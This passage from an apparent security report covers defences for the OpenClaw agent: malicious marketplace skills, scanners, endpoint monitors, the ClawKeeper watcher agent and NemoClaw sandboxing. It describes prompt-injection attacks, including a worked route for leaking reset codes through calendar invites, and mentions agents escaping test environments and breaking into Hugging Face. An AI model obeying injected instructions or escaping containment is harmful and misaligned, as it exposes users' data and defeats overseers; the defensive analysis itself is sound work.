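The remaining two contained nothing that a virus scanner would normally look for. One, money-radar, gave advice on banks and brokerages, but instructed the agent to use links that earned money-radar's author a commission. The author could change the recommended products from an outside server. Any scanner would struggle to flag money-radar, since recommending financial products was its stated purpose. The other, letssendit, directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch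 a new token, which the operator could buy at the lowest price before anyone else.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The marketplace had nearly 50,000 skills by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Unit 42 was documenting ways past the scanners, so its five cases can't be used to estimate how many other skills got through. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's security product, which Unit 42 recommends alongside its findings.

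### Why a good scanner still makes many mistakes

In mid-February ClawHub had about 10,700 skills, of which Koi considered 824 malicious. A scanner that caught 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones would catch about 783 of the 824 and miss about 41. It would also flag about 198 of the 9,876 harmless skills, so roughly four in five of its flags would be correct.

The 41 missed skills could still reach many people. Antiy found that 60 malicious packages from one account had 14,285 downloads in total, or about 238 each. At that rate, users would download the 41 skills nearly 9,800 times, though not every download leads to an infection.

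The flags become less reliable as the share of malicious skills falls. In June OpenClaw published scan results for 67,453 skills, with 206 rated malicious. With the same accuracy as before, the hypothetical scanner would catch about 196 of these and wrongly flag about 1,345 harmless skills, so about seven out of eight flags would be false alarms. If ClawHub blocked everything flagged, it would shut out honest authors whose skills were harmless, and if it only added warnings, users would learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

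Snyk reports that its most serious alerts produced no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills from another marketplace, skills.sh. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a 2% false-alarm rate would still have a 13% chance of raising none on 100 skills. Popular skills are also probably made more carefully than the average skill on ClawHub.

The results OpenClaw published in June came from a new arrangement with the chipmaker Nvidia. ClawHub now checks skills before listing them. An AI agent running on an OpenAI model weighs the results of VirusTotal, ClawHub's own code check and SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive access. The three scanners rarely agreed, and all three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the marketplace but only 14 of the 206 skills ultimately rated malicious, while VirusTotal flagged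 150 of those.

OpenClaw says the scanners' results differ because they look for different things, which is plausible. But the 206 are the AI agent's own verdicts, so they can't show how many malicious skills it missed. It rated another 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, as suspicious, and a warning on that many skills gives users little help in choosing.

### Making skills declare their permissions

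Phone permissions limit what an app can do whether or not anyone has identified it as malicious. An app must ask before using the camera, and that permission doesn't let it read the user's contacts. Auth0, which sells login systems, pointed out that OpenClaw skills had no equivalent. When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning, it advised users to review the permissions a skill requests, but the skill standard gave authors no uniform way to request them.

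Jamieson O'Reilly, who had warned about exposed OpenClaw servers in January and later became the project's security adviser, proposed requiring every skill to declare what it can do, in a form visible to users, before it runs. In March VentureBeat reported that the maintainers of the Agent Skills standard, led mainly by Anthropic and the web company Vercel, were discussing the idea.

As of October 2026, the standard still had no field for permissions. Its optional, experimental "allowed-tools" field lists pre-approved tools that the skill may use. As grith points out, naming a tool for reading files doesn't specify which files it may read. grith sells software that enforces such limits, but the criticism is correct. There is also no formal process for deciding on the proposal. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source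 office (GW OSPO), reports that Anthropic still maintains the standard and that people make proposals in an online discussion thread.

ClawHub can act without waiting for the standard, and it already asks authors, in its *Skill format*, to declare what a skill needs to run. In February the OpenClaw developer vincentkoc (2026) proposed adding seven categories of access, including files, the network and messaging, in *feat(capabilities): Initial capability manifest support (legacy + map)*. The proposal, still open in March, would have displayed the declarations without blocking skills that lacked them. ClawHub's scans now check for missing declarations. One scan, reported in ClawHub's *OpenClaw Manager*, gave a skill a medium-severity warning because the skill offered network features without declaring the corresponding permissions.

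A skill's declared permissions protect users only if something outside the skill enforces them. With enforcement, the fake weather tool could have contacted a weather service but not read the agent's keys. Restricting the agent would not have protected people who pasted the malicious command into the Terminal themselves, because the agent never ran it. It also would not have stopped money-radar, which needed internet access for its stated purpose and misused it. Enforced permissions would limit the damage from many malicious skills, but ClawHub would still have to look for those skills.

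### What ClawHub owed its users

Antiy compares ClawHub with the phone app stores, which review apps before listing them, analyze them automatically, spot-check them by hand and handle user reports. Antiy helped Chinese phone makers design such checks, so it knows the subject and has an interest in recommending them. App stores sometimes let malicious apps through too, but Apple and Google also write the operating systems, which still require those apps to ask for access to features such as the camera. By contrast, a malicious skill that gets past ClawHub's checks can use everything the agent can.

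This makes checking more important on ClawHub than on a phone, but the project had far less money for it. By early February, authors were submitting over 500 skills a day. Reviewing each by hand for ten minutes would take about 83 hours a day, or roughly ten full-time reviewers. No one could reasonably expect that of a free project that had been a hobby three months earlier.

Simpler measures would have prevented much of the harm. On 31 January a single account published 354 malicious skills. A limit of five skills a day for new accounts would have stopped nearly all of them, with little inconvenience to honest authors. ClawHub could also have held each skill back until its scan finished, which it began doing only in June, four months after Koi's report. It could have searched for the fake prerequisites that Koi had described and removed omnicogg when JFrog identified it.

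The maintainers did respond quickly in other ways. They removed many malicious skills within days of Koi's report, started scanning the same month and later published their scan results for other researchers to use. They can't be expected to guarantee that every skill is safe, and users who paste an unexplained command into the Terminal are taking an obvious risk. But ClawHub is OpenClaw's official marketplace, and a user can't easily find out that one account has uploaded hundreds of near-identical skills or that a researcher has already reported one. ClawHub's operators could see the uploads and receive the reports, so they owed users at least the easy checks and prompt action on those reports.

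## Security firms' tools for finding and stopping agents

ClawHub checks skills before users download them. Once an agent is running, the next chance to stop it is on the computer itself. Many companies already have endpoint tools, which are security software that monitors the programs on a computer. These tools record which programs start others, what commands they run and what they connect to, then compare the record with signs of known attacks. They have deeper access to the operating system than ordinary software, so they can shut an agent down without its cooperation. That access also means their own errors can do serious damage, as when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in 2024.

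OpenClaw was an awkward case for these tools because it is legitimate software that employees install on purpose. Security firms therefore began by helping companies find it and decide whether they wanted it.

### Finding and removing OpenClaw

CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026), published in early February, describes how to detect OpenClaw. One clue is a computer looking up the internet address of openclaw.ai, but this is weak evidence because opening the website in a browser causes the same lookup. CrowdStrike's software can therefore search the machine for the installed package as well, and a separate scan from outside looks for control pages that a company has left open to the internet.

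To remove the agent, the company can run a script that checks for running processes, installed files and entries that start OpenClaw automatically. The script ends the processes, uninstalls the software and deletes the agent's folders, including those left from when it was called Clawdbot. Deleting the folders removes the logins saved in them but doesn't cancel any that an attacker has already copied, so the company still has to change those passwords.

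Removal works well when nobody wanted the agent. After the attack on Cline put OpenClaw on thousands of systems, an administrator with this kind of tool could have removed it from every company machine at once. McKerchar explains in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that Sophos took a similar approach, adding a detection rule that classes OpenClaw as a potentially unwanted application, a category for programs that aren't malware but that a company may not want. Its analysts also searched customers' systems for installations.

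Employees often want the agent, though. McKerchar, Sophos's security chief, thinks most organisations with reasonably mature controls could block OpenClaw or restrict it to a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. Randolph Barr, his counterpart at Cequence Security, told Muncaster (2026), in *Agentic Threats*, that blocking is "not a scalable strategy" because staff will get around it. Both are probably right, since a company can keep OpenClaw off its own laptops but can't stop an employee installing it on a computer at home. Diana Kelley of Noma Security suggests classifying each installation as approved, tolerated with limits, or denied, and offering staff an alternative to anything denied.

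### What the firms released in autumn 2026

A company that allows agents needs to supervise them, and most of the autumn's new products help it do so. Falcon Guardian, which CrowdStrike (2026) introduced on 1 September, keeps an inventory of the agents on a company's Windows and Mac computers. It also connects each action to the prompt, tool and skill behind it, so an investigator could trace a deleted file back to the request that led to it. Administrators can also list which agents may run. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026), this ability to block agents was the main addition to an earlier product that went on general sale in December.

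On 3 November CrowdStrike released what it calls an AI kill switch. CrowdStrike (2026) says it terminates malicious agents and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that the released version only cuts an agent off from its language model at a gateway, a checkpoint for AI traffic. CrowdStrike still plans to let it end the agent's process on the computer, but has given no date. The company does warn customers that its release page may include unreleased features.

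Cutting off an agent's access to its model is still useful, because the agent can't choose another action without it. Doing so would probably have ended the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox sooner than her messages did. But it doesn't interrupt a command that is already running, and it has no effect on an agent whose traffic bypasses the gateway, for example because the model runs on the same computer as the agent.

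CrowdStrike can also inspect prompts and block malicious ones inside five coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. OpenClaw isn't supported, so a company that allows it has to rely more on the gateway and on what the agent visibly does to the computer.

Palo Alto Networks got into this market partly by buying Koi, the firm that had counted ClawHub's malicious skills. The purchase closed in April, according to StorageNewsletter's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Koi to Secure the Agentic Endpoint* (2026). Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Endpoint Security (AES)* (2026) describes the resulting product, which covers browser extensions, language models running on the computer, AI applications that employees install themselves, and the connections between agents and outside tools.

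In March, SentinelOne released a product that finds the servers that connect a company's agents to their tools and can stop agents from sending out business data, as SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne, Snyk introduce new tools for securing AI agents* (2026) reported. On 21 October, it gave early users access to a second product that locates agents and can halt malicious or unintended actions, according to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026). Trend Micro advised security chiefs to treat an OpenClaw installation as strictly as a server that the business depends on, according to Li and colleagues.

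### Why a misled agent looks normal

Endpoint tools are best at catching programs that don't belong on a computer. A company's endpoint tool has a fair chance of recognising Atomic Stealer, for example, which the fake prerequisites on ClawHub installed. The tool has much less evidence to work with when an agent obeys a hostile email.

VentureBeat gives the example of an agent that summarises a forwarded email containing a hidden instruction to send out credentials. The agent sends them through a service it is allowed to use, with its own valid login. The firewall records a successful request and the endpoint tool records a normal process. CrowdStrike acknowledges that this is hard to detect, and describes agents' behaviour as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity".

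The firms disagree about how well endpoint tools can monitor agents. CrowdStrike argues that the endpoint is the only place where a defender can see everything an agent executes. Palo Alto Networks says that traditional endpoint tools lack visibility into agents. SentinelOne's product chief makes the same complaint in *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), saying that much of the activity happens inside the agent's own software. Each argument favours the firm's own products, but the arguments are compatible. A conventional endpoint tool can record that an agent sent an email, but a defender also needs to see the conversation to judge whether the agent should have sent it. The newer products therefore connect to the agent itself or to its model traffic.

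A monitor may not be able to detect an impostor from the conversation either. In Varonis's test, the impostor asked for the customer list in words a real colleague could have used. A monitor would have had to check who was asking, which is the step the agent got wrong.

CrowdStrike has published one test of its own with OpenClaw. A bot on the chat service Discord answered newcomers' questions in a public channel but could also read the moderators' private one. An attacker posted a message, presented as a memory test, that asked the bot to repeat the latest message from the other channels, and the bot published private messages. When CrowdStrike's filter was in place, it caught the same message before the bot acted on it. Because the test used a single, fairly crude attack, it shows that the filter can work, but not how often it would catch an attacker who tried fifty different wordings.

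Another approach is to learn how each agent and its owner normally behave and flag departures, even when they break no rule. CrowdStrike announced such a product in November. This approach should work well for agents that do the same job every day, for example by flagging an invoice-sorting agent that opens the payroll files. A personal assistant is harder to monitor this way because its user may ask for something new every day.

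Companies can also reduce what there is to steal. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) recommends giving agents credentials that cover one task and then expire, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. CrowdStrike sells a service that grants an agent access only when needed and withdraws it at signs of misuse. A stolen login stops working once it expires, even if nobody noticed the theft. However, these measures limit access, a principle known as least privilege, more than they detect threats, and they work only for accounts the company administers.

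### Six defences built in fourteen days

Early in the year, six teams released defences for OpenClaw within fourteen days of one another. VentureBeat compared them in March.

| Defence | What it does | Keeps passwords away from the agent's tools |
|---|---|---|
| ClawSec | Watches important files for changes and restricts outgoing connections | No |
| VirusTotal scanning | Checks skills on ClawHub | No |
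| Cisco's scanner | Checks a skill's code and instructions | No |
| IronClaw | Replaces OpenClaw with a rewritten agent that runs tools in sandboxes | Yes |
| Carapace | Replaces OpenClaw with a rewritten agent that has stricter defaults | Yes, in encrypted storage |
| NanoClaw | Replaces OpenClaw with a very small agent that runs in containers | Partly, by limiting which folders it can open |

None of the six monitored the meaning of an agent's actions as it worked. Cisco's scanner uses a language model to interpret a skill's instructions, but it does not examine the agent's later behaviour. None of the six therefore protected against the kind of theft described above, in which an agent sends out private data by permitted means.

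VentureBeat found two other weaknesses that none of the six defences fixed. When several agents or skills share a conversation or memory, a malicious instruction that reaches one can influence the rest, sometimes weeks later. Agents that delegate work to one another don't verify who is sending the instructions, so an attacker who controls one agent can exploit the others' trust in it.

Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, considers the spread of instructions through shared memory the hardest of the three problems to fix, because it comes from prompt injection and affects every agent built on a language model. He thinks better isolation and checks while agents are running could help considerably with the other two.

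VentureBeat based its comparison on published documentation and security audits. It didn't test the tools by attacking them, so the comparison shows which protections each tool offered but not how well they worked. Some of these protections would also help against theft without having to interpret meaning. For example, ClawSec's restriction on outgoing connections could stop an agent from sending passwords to an unknown server, but not from emailing them if email is permitted.

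### ClawKeeper, an agent that watches another agent

If security tools lack judgement about what an agent is doing, a second agent might supply it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ClawKeeper* as part of a free set of protections for OpenClaw.

ClawKeeper includes a skill containing safety rules, but the agent may ignore them, and an attacker can tell it to delete them. A plugin uses ordinary code to correct unsafe settings, log the agent's activity and detect changes to its configuration files. The plugin follows fixed rules, so it can miss attacks that its developers didn't foresee.

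The more original part is the Watcher, a separate copy of OpenClaw that only supervises the working agent. Plugins in that agent send the Watcher the conversation and a record of every tool call. When the Watcher judges that the work is becoming unsafe, it signals the agent to pause and ask the user for confirmation.

A hostile email can contain instructions for the working agent to uninstall its safety skills, but the Watcher stays in place because it is a separate program. It still relies on plugins inside the working agent for its information, and Liu and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker can get such plugins removed. The Watcher also runs on a language model and reads what the working agent has read, so an email that fooled the agent might also fool the Watcher.

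To test ClawKeeper, Liu and colleagues wrote 140 attacks in seven categories, half of them simple and half complex. They ran each attack on a fresh installation of OpenClaw using the Chinese model GLM-5. They tested seven other free defences the same way, each in the categories it covered. Two people reviewed every run and counted a success only if the defence blocked the threat without disrupting legitimate functions.

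| Type of attack | ClawKeeper | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% (ClawSec) |
| Leaking passwords or private data | 85% | 70% (OSPG) |
| Exceeding the agent's permissions | 85% | 60% (ClawBands) |
| Destructive commands | 90% | 45% (ClawBands) |
| Tampering with configuration files | 90% | 65% (SecureClaw) |
| Exploiting unsafe settings | 85% | 65% (ClawBands) |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% (Clawscan-Skills) |

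ClawKeeper did best in every category, and no other defence covered more than three. It blocked 123 of the 140 attacks. The percentages for each category are rough because each had only 20 attacks. A defence that blocks 18 out of 20 could have a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

There are bigger reasons for caution. Liu and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks, which makes it easier for the defence to fit the test. They give no score for OpenClaw without any defence, so it is unclear how many attacks GLM-5 would have refused by itself. The number may be large, because ClawSec scored 65% on prompt injection even though their own feature comparison lists it as having no defence against such attacks.

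The main test also consisted entirely of attacks, so it didn't measure how often ClawKeeper would interrupt a harmless task. A user who keeps getting needless warnings will start approving everything. In a separate simulation, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it learned from 100 new attacks. Those attacks came from the same seven categories, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

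### Protection at work and at home

ClawKeeper is one of the few defences with a version meant for individuals. Its Watcher can run on the user's own computer, which keeps private data there but takes about as much computing power as a second copy of OpenClaw. Companies can instead have one Watcher on a server supervise many agents, but they must then send it their conversations.

The commercial products are designed for companies that own the computers and employ someone to run the controls. A person at home has no administrator to draw up a list of approved agents and no analyst to read the alerts. Some tools are free, including ClawSec and Cisco's scanner, but users have to know about them, install them and understand the results. The users most likely to do this are also the most likely to have turned on OpenClaw's sandbox. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none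 that both ran on the user's own machine and was secure enough for a large company.

Chris Boyd's runaway messages and the Australian gym booking both came from agents doing personal errands, which company security products rarely cover. Boyd's contacts and the customer who lost a place on the waiting list had even less protection, because they could not have bought a product to prevent what happened to them.

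Agents on personal devices also endanger employers, according to an assessment by the security firm Kaspersky cited by VentureBeat, because those devices often hold work logins and settings for the company network. A strict ban at the office can increase the risk if employees move their agents to a home computer that the company can't monitor.

Workplace monitoring also reduces employees' privacy. CrowdStrike said its monitoring of desktop AI applications would show security teams the full content of employees' prompts. Someone who uses an agent for both work and private email might therefore reveal much more to their employer than they intended.

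A security firm has agreed to protect only its customers, so it would be hard to blame CrowdStrike for an agent on a non-customer's laptop. But firms that sell antivirus software to households could easily add a warning that appears when OpenClaw's control page is open to the internet or its sandbox is off. Both conditions are simple to check, and checking them doesn't require judging the purpose of the agent's actions.

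### How far to trust the sellers

The most quoted figure for unapproved use at work comes from the security firm Token Security, which found employees running OpenClaw without permission at 22% of its corporate customers. This is a share of companies, not of employees, and a single installation was presumably enough for a company to count. VentureBeat calls the figure a minimum, which is reasonable for Token's customers, since Token may have missed some installations. The share among all companies could be lower, because businesses that buy this kind of security may employ more programmers than most, and programmers were among the first to try OpenClaw.

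Token also sells protection against the risk it measured. SentinelOne (2026) cited a forecast by the research company Gartner that spending on AI security would grow by 73.9% a year from 2024 to 2029, to roughly sixteen times the starting amount. The industry's sales language has also become more dramatic. SentinelOne's chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, said in October that every assumption behind security had been "totally shattered into pieces" (Alspach, 2026). McKerchar, who also works in the industry, disagrees, pointing out that security teams have always managed imperfect systems and that language models don't fundamentally change this.

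Security firms' numbers can be accurate even if the firms benefit from large ones. Koi published the malicious skills it found, and the maintainers removed many of them. Token's 22% figure has no such support. Counts of exposed installations vary too widely to confirm one another. Bitsight found more than 30,000 by early February, Muncaster cites a report of over 135,000, and Li and colleagues cite reports of about 500,000 facing the internet by late March. OpenClaw's growth and different definitions of exposure may explain some of the difference.

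The firms' best argument is that someone independent of an agent's developer should monitor it. A company may use Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw at the same time, and none of their developers is well placed to supervise the other two agents. CrowdStrike says its software is on hundreds of millions of devices, so a pattern it finds at one customer can help protect the rest. A security firm also has less reason than an agent's developer to play down that agent's faults.

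This is a good argument for outside monitors, but it doesn't show that current ones can recognise a misled agent. The best-known independent tests of endpoint tools come from MITRE, an American non-profit that imitates the methods of known hacking groups. CrowdStrike's *Elia Zaitsev*, a page of articles by the firm's technology chief, reports 100% detection and no false positives in the 2025 round. That is good evidence about conventional break-ins, but weak evidence about whether the tools can detect an agent that reads a deceptive email and uses its owner's login to reply.

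University researchers are more reserved about tools made for agents. Li and colleagues conclude that third-party defences mostly make attacks harder or limit the damage without fixing the underlying faults, above all the model's inability to separate instructions from other text. Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test of a security firm's agent tool, a trial of ClawSec, which comes from a SentinelOne subsidiary. ClawSec stopped 65% of prompt injections, 50% of attempts to extract private data and 45% of malicious skills. But the testers had made a rival defence, and ClawSec is a free add-on, so SentinelOne's paid products may do better. Buyers would need a test that mixes deceptive emails with ordinary office work, run by someone who sells neither the agent nor the monitor.

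## Nvidia's containment software for open agents

Containment limits in advance what an agent can reach, so it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising misuse. In March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released NemoClaw, free software that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Nvidia describes it as an "early-preview reference stack for a trusted operator on one host", meaning a working example for one person on one computer. NemoClaw also supports two other agents, Hermes and LangChain's Deep Agents Code.

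NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, while OpenClaw's own sandbox holds only the agent's tools. NemoClaw's sandbox comes from OpenShell, an Nvidia program for running many kinds of agents. NemoClaw supplies the setup and a list of rules suited to OpenClaw.

### How the sandbox works

Programs open files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block access. NemoClaw uses a Linux feature called Landlock to give the kernel a fixed list of folders the agent can access. The agent can write to two of them, /sandbox and /tmp, while the system folders are read-only (Nvidia, 2026). The user's photos and tax returns stay outside the sandbox unless the user copies them in. Changing the list requires building a new sandbox.

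A hostile email can lead the model to request a file, but it can't change the kernel's limits on access, because the kernel doesn't interpret the email's text. The limits also apply to code the agent writes and any programs it starts, as Nvidia points out in its description of OpenShell. Separate limits stop the agent from gaining administrator powers or starting so many programs that the computer freezes.

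Everything the agent sends over the network passes through a checkpoint that blocks any destination not on its list. Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* explains that a rule can specify the destination, the program that may contact it and the kind of request that program may make. The ready-made rule for GitHub lets only the Git program connect, so a script written by the agent can't. OpenShell identifies a program by the kernel's record of its location and by a hash of its contents, so an attacker can't get around a rule by renaming or replacing a program.

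For some destinations, OpenShell also decrypts the traffic. It can then distinguish requests to read data from requests to send, change or delete it, and see which part of the service each request concerns. For other destinations, it checks only the address, port and program, and passes the contents through unread. If the agent tries to reach an unlisted destination, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the user whether to allow it. An approval lasts until the user destroys the sandbox, so a hasty one can give the agent continued access to an unsafe destination.

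Nvidia calls these rules "deny-by-default", but they allow access to some sites from the start. In April these included GitHub, ClawHub and Telegram, according to Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). The current default setup, called Balanced, also allows several sites where programmers download software. Nvidia warns that the agent could send files, credentials or conversation history to any destination it can reach.

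OpenShell normally keeps the key to the language model outside the sandbox, as Docker's product does. It protects web search keys in a similar way, giving the agent only a placeholder and replacing it with the real key in requests to the relevant search company, so a stolen placeholder would be useless. But NemoClaw keeps the WhatsApp login inside the sandbox because it changes with use, and a misled agent might be able to reveal it.

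OpenShell also controls which company's model receives the agent's requests. That company still receives whatever the agent has read, so Nvidia recommends running a model on the user's own hardware for sensitive tasks.

One protection has become weaker since June, when Nvidia (2026) described the folder containing OpenClaw's settings as locked against changes by the agent. According to the current documentation, the agent can change the folder, and users shouldn't rely on it as a boundary. The network rules and model keys are outside the sandbox, so the agent can't weaken those protections. But users who depend on OpenClaw's own settings, for example to restrict its chat channels, can no longer assume that those settings will stay the same.

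### An agent with a mailbox and a calendar

Suppose a user wants an agent to find appointments in their email and add them to their calendar. Their mail company, like Microsoft, handles reading, sending and calendar entries at a single web address, so a rule that named only the address would allow all three. Nvidia describes its ready-made Outlook rule only as giving the agent access to email. A careful user therefore writes a narrower rule that permits only requests to read the mailbox and create calendar entries. They also choose NemoClaw's Restricted setup, which blocks the software-download sites.

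Then a hostile email arrives, and the model follows every instruction in it. The table shows what happens under this rule and under a looser one that also lets the agent send email.

| What the email tells the agent to do | Read mail, add calendar entries | Also send mail |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the inbox to an unknown server | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reveal the key to the language model | No key in the sandbox | No key in the sandbox |
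| Copy a tax return from the user's documents | No such file in the sandbox | No such file in the sandbox |
| Delete the inbox | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email password-reset messages to the attacker | Blocked | Goes through |
| Add a false appointment | Goes through | Goes through |
| Invite the attacker to an event that has private text in its description | Goes through | Goes through |

The narrower rule holds up well, given that the attacker has full control of the model. Its weakness is in the last row. The mail company sends the text of a calendar entry to each guest, so an agent that can't send mail can still invite the attacker to an event called "Lunch" and paste a reset code into the description.

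NemoClaw's rules for ordinary web requests can't distinguish a calendar entry with guests from one without, because both go to the same part of the service as the same type of request. A user might solve this by connecting the calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools, because OpenShell can check the names of the parameters in an MCP request, including a guest list. But the user would only know to do this after realising that a calendar can send mail.

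Now the user wants the agent to confirm the appointments, so they let it send mail. An email confirming an appointment with the dentist and an email sending copies of the password resets to a thief both leave through the same program, to the same network address, as the same type of request. They differ only in the recipient and the text, which these rules don't examine. OpenShell prompts the user about new destinations, so it doesn't prompt them about each message sent through a mail service they have already allowed.

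A stricter control could let the agent write only to people the user has written to before. That would stop the thief, and it would probably have stopped the agent in Varonis's test from sending 247 customer records to an impostor. But it wouldn't stop an agent from forwarding a user's complaint about their manager to the manager. The recipient is familiar and the text contains no password, so the control can't detect that the user would never have sent the message.

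The gym booking in Australia would have been just as hard to control with a boundary, because booking a class and cancelling a stranger's place both required sending changes to the same booking service.

### What happened when researchers attacked it

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that an agent's software should treat the language model as a user whom an attacker may already control. They compare the software to an operating system, which should stay secure even when someone tricks a user into running malware, because the kernel doesn't trust the user's programs.

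The researchers tried 16 attacks on each of four agents, including OpenClaw with its default settings and the spring version of NemoClaw. All four agents used the same openly downloadable Qwen model. Before each attack, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to a clean copy. They recorded the agent's actions with a monitor in the kernel instead of relying on its own report. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

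| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Attacks that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

NemoClaw worked better as a sandbox than its 11 failures suggest. It stopped five attacks: rewriting the agent's code, changing its settings, reading a secret from its environment, taking a password from the home folder and fetching an arbitrary web page. A boundary around the agent should prevent most of these. Most of the successful attacks took place inside the boundary, where a skill could read another skill's data or falsify the agent's memory, and someone in a chat could delete the logs. The result on settings may no longer hold, because the agent can now change its own.

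Several of the tests also covered protections that Nvidia doesn't promise. In 11 of the 16, the attacker was someone with permission to chat with the agent, and in three of those the attacker went after other users' information. NemoClaw is meant for one trusted operator, so its failure to keep users apart isn't surprising. For a person who uses it alone, the more worrying result is that all four agents sent an unwanted message to a third person when told to. As in the mail example, a hostile email could contain the same instruction.

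Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models and concluded that the choice of model makes little difference to many of them. Their figures for OpenClaw show a larger effect than that suggests. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks succeeded, although the researchers didn't rework their prompts for OpenClaw, as a persistent attacker would. On IronClaw, the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to six. A cautious model is clearly worth having where there is no sandbox, but unlike NemoClaw's file limits, its refusals depend on how the attack is worded.

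### Smaller and rewritten agents

Some developers have built isolation into the agent instead of running the whole agent in a sandbox. IronClaw, from the company NEAR AI, reimplements the OpenClaw idea in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. It runs individual tools in small sandboxes, each with access to the agent's workspace and a list of permitted web addresses. This can prevent some of the access that a malicious skill has in NemoClaw, which puts everything in one sandbox and so exposes whatever other skills have left there.

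IronClaw's isolation doesn't cover tools it reaches through MCP, and in the tests an attacker could still change its settings and make it fetch any web page. Like the other three agents, it also puts the output of every tool into one conversation with the model, so text from a malicious page can influence how it uses the next tool. Even so, IronClaw was the only one of the four that didn't run a command hidden in a file it had been told to read. Part of its good score comes from having fewer features, since four of the attacks targeted features it lacks.

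NanoClaw takes a different approach. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists it as an assistant that runs in containers and aims for simplicity. Less code is easier for an outsider to read in full, but Pirch and colleagues point out that a small codebase doesn't isolate anything by itself, so NanoClaw's protection has to come from its containers. They didn't test NanoClaw, but they did test Nanobot, another small agent, with a core of under 6,000 lines. It withstood more attacks than any other agent they tested, but only after they turned on its sandbox, which is off by default.

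People who choose an agent with built-in isolation have less to set up, but they give up some of OpenClaw's features and connections, which may be why few people seem to have switched. In May, IronClaw had about 12,000 stars on GitHub and NemoClaw about 20,000, against 366,000 for OpenClaw. Stars are a poor measure of use, but a gap that wide suggests most people who run OpenClaw use neither.

### The Open Agent Safety Platform

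On 28 September Nvidia made OpenShell part of its Open Agent Safety Platform. Nvidia (2026) justified the platform by citing reports from several AI labs that agents had broken out of their test environments. It compared the platform to web browsers, which became safer once they ran each page in its own sandboxed tab, so a malicious page could no longer infect the whole computer.

*Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes the main addition, Sentry, as a hardware stop switch. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate Nvidia chip that handles a server's data traffic. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine or stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent exceeds its permitted limits, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In some of Nvidia's data-centre systems, the chip is on the only path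 between the agent and its model, so an agent that escaped its sandbox, or even took over the server's operating system, would still have to get past the chip to receive its next instruction.

This is a useful second barrier because sandboxes have flaws. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, reports that in 2025 the security firm Wiz found a critical flaw in Nvidia's own container software that let programs escape their containers. Sentry helps much less when an agent sends a harmful email through a permitted account, because the agent stays within its limits, and stopping it in milliseconds is useful only after something has determined that it should be stopped.

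Kobie (2026), in *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, linked the platform to an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The platform could plausibly have stopped the attack, but only if OpenAI had run the agents inside it, with rules strict enough to close the route they took. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by installing the platform, because it contains only the agents that someone runs inside it.

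More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft and two of the largest security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These organisations may not all depend on it. Some security firms already run their products on Nvidia's hardware, so they have reason to cooperate with Nvidia even though it now competes for part of their business. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to the workplace chat service Slack, where staff can approve or reject an agent's request for more access.

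OpenShell is free to download, and Nvidia says others can extend it to Arm and Intel hardware. Sentry is optional and needs a BlueField-4 chip, which Nvidia builds into its data-centre systems, so people running OpenClaw on a laptop can't use it. Nvidia's principles for the platform divide responsibility among AI labs, businesses and hardware makers, but don't include home users.

### Nvidia's interest, and the limits of its reach

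Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on. Agents need a lot of computing when they work all day, so Nvidia would sell more chips if companies trusted agents enough to leave them running. An early version of NemoClaw sent all model requests to Nemotron, Nvidia's own model, on Nvidia's servers. Users can now choose other companies' models or run one on their own computers, though the documentation still suggests Nvidia's service for general use. By default, NemoClaw also sends Nvidia usage statistics, but not passwords or content. Users can turn this off.

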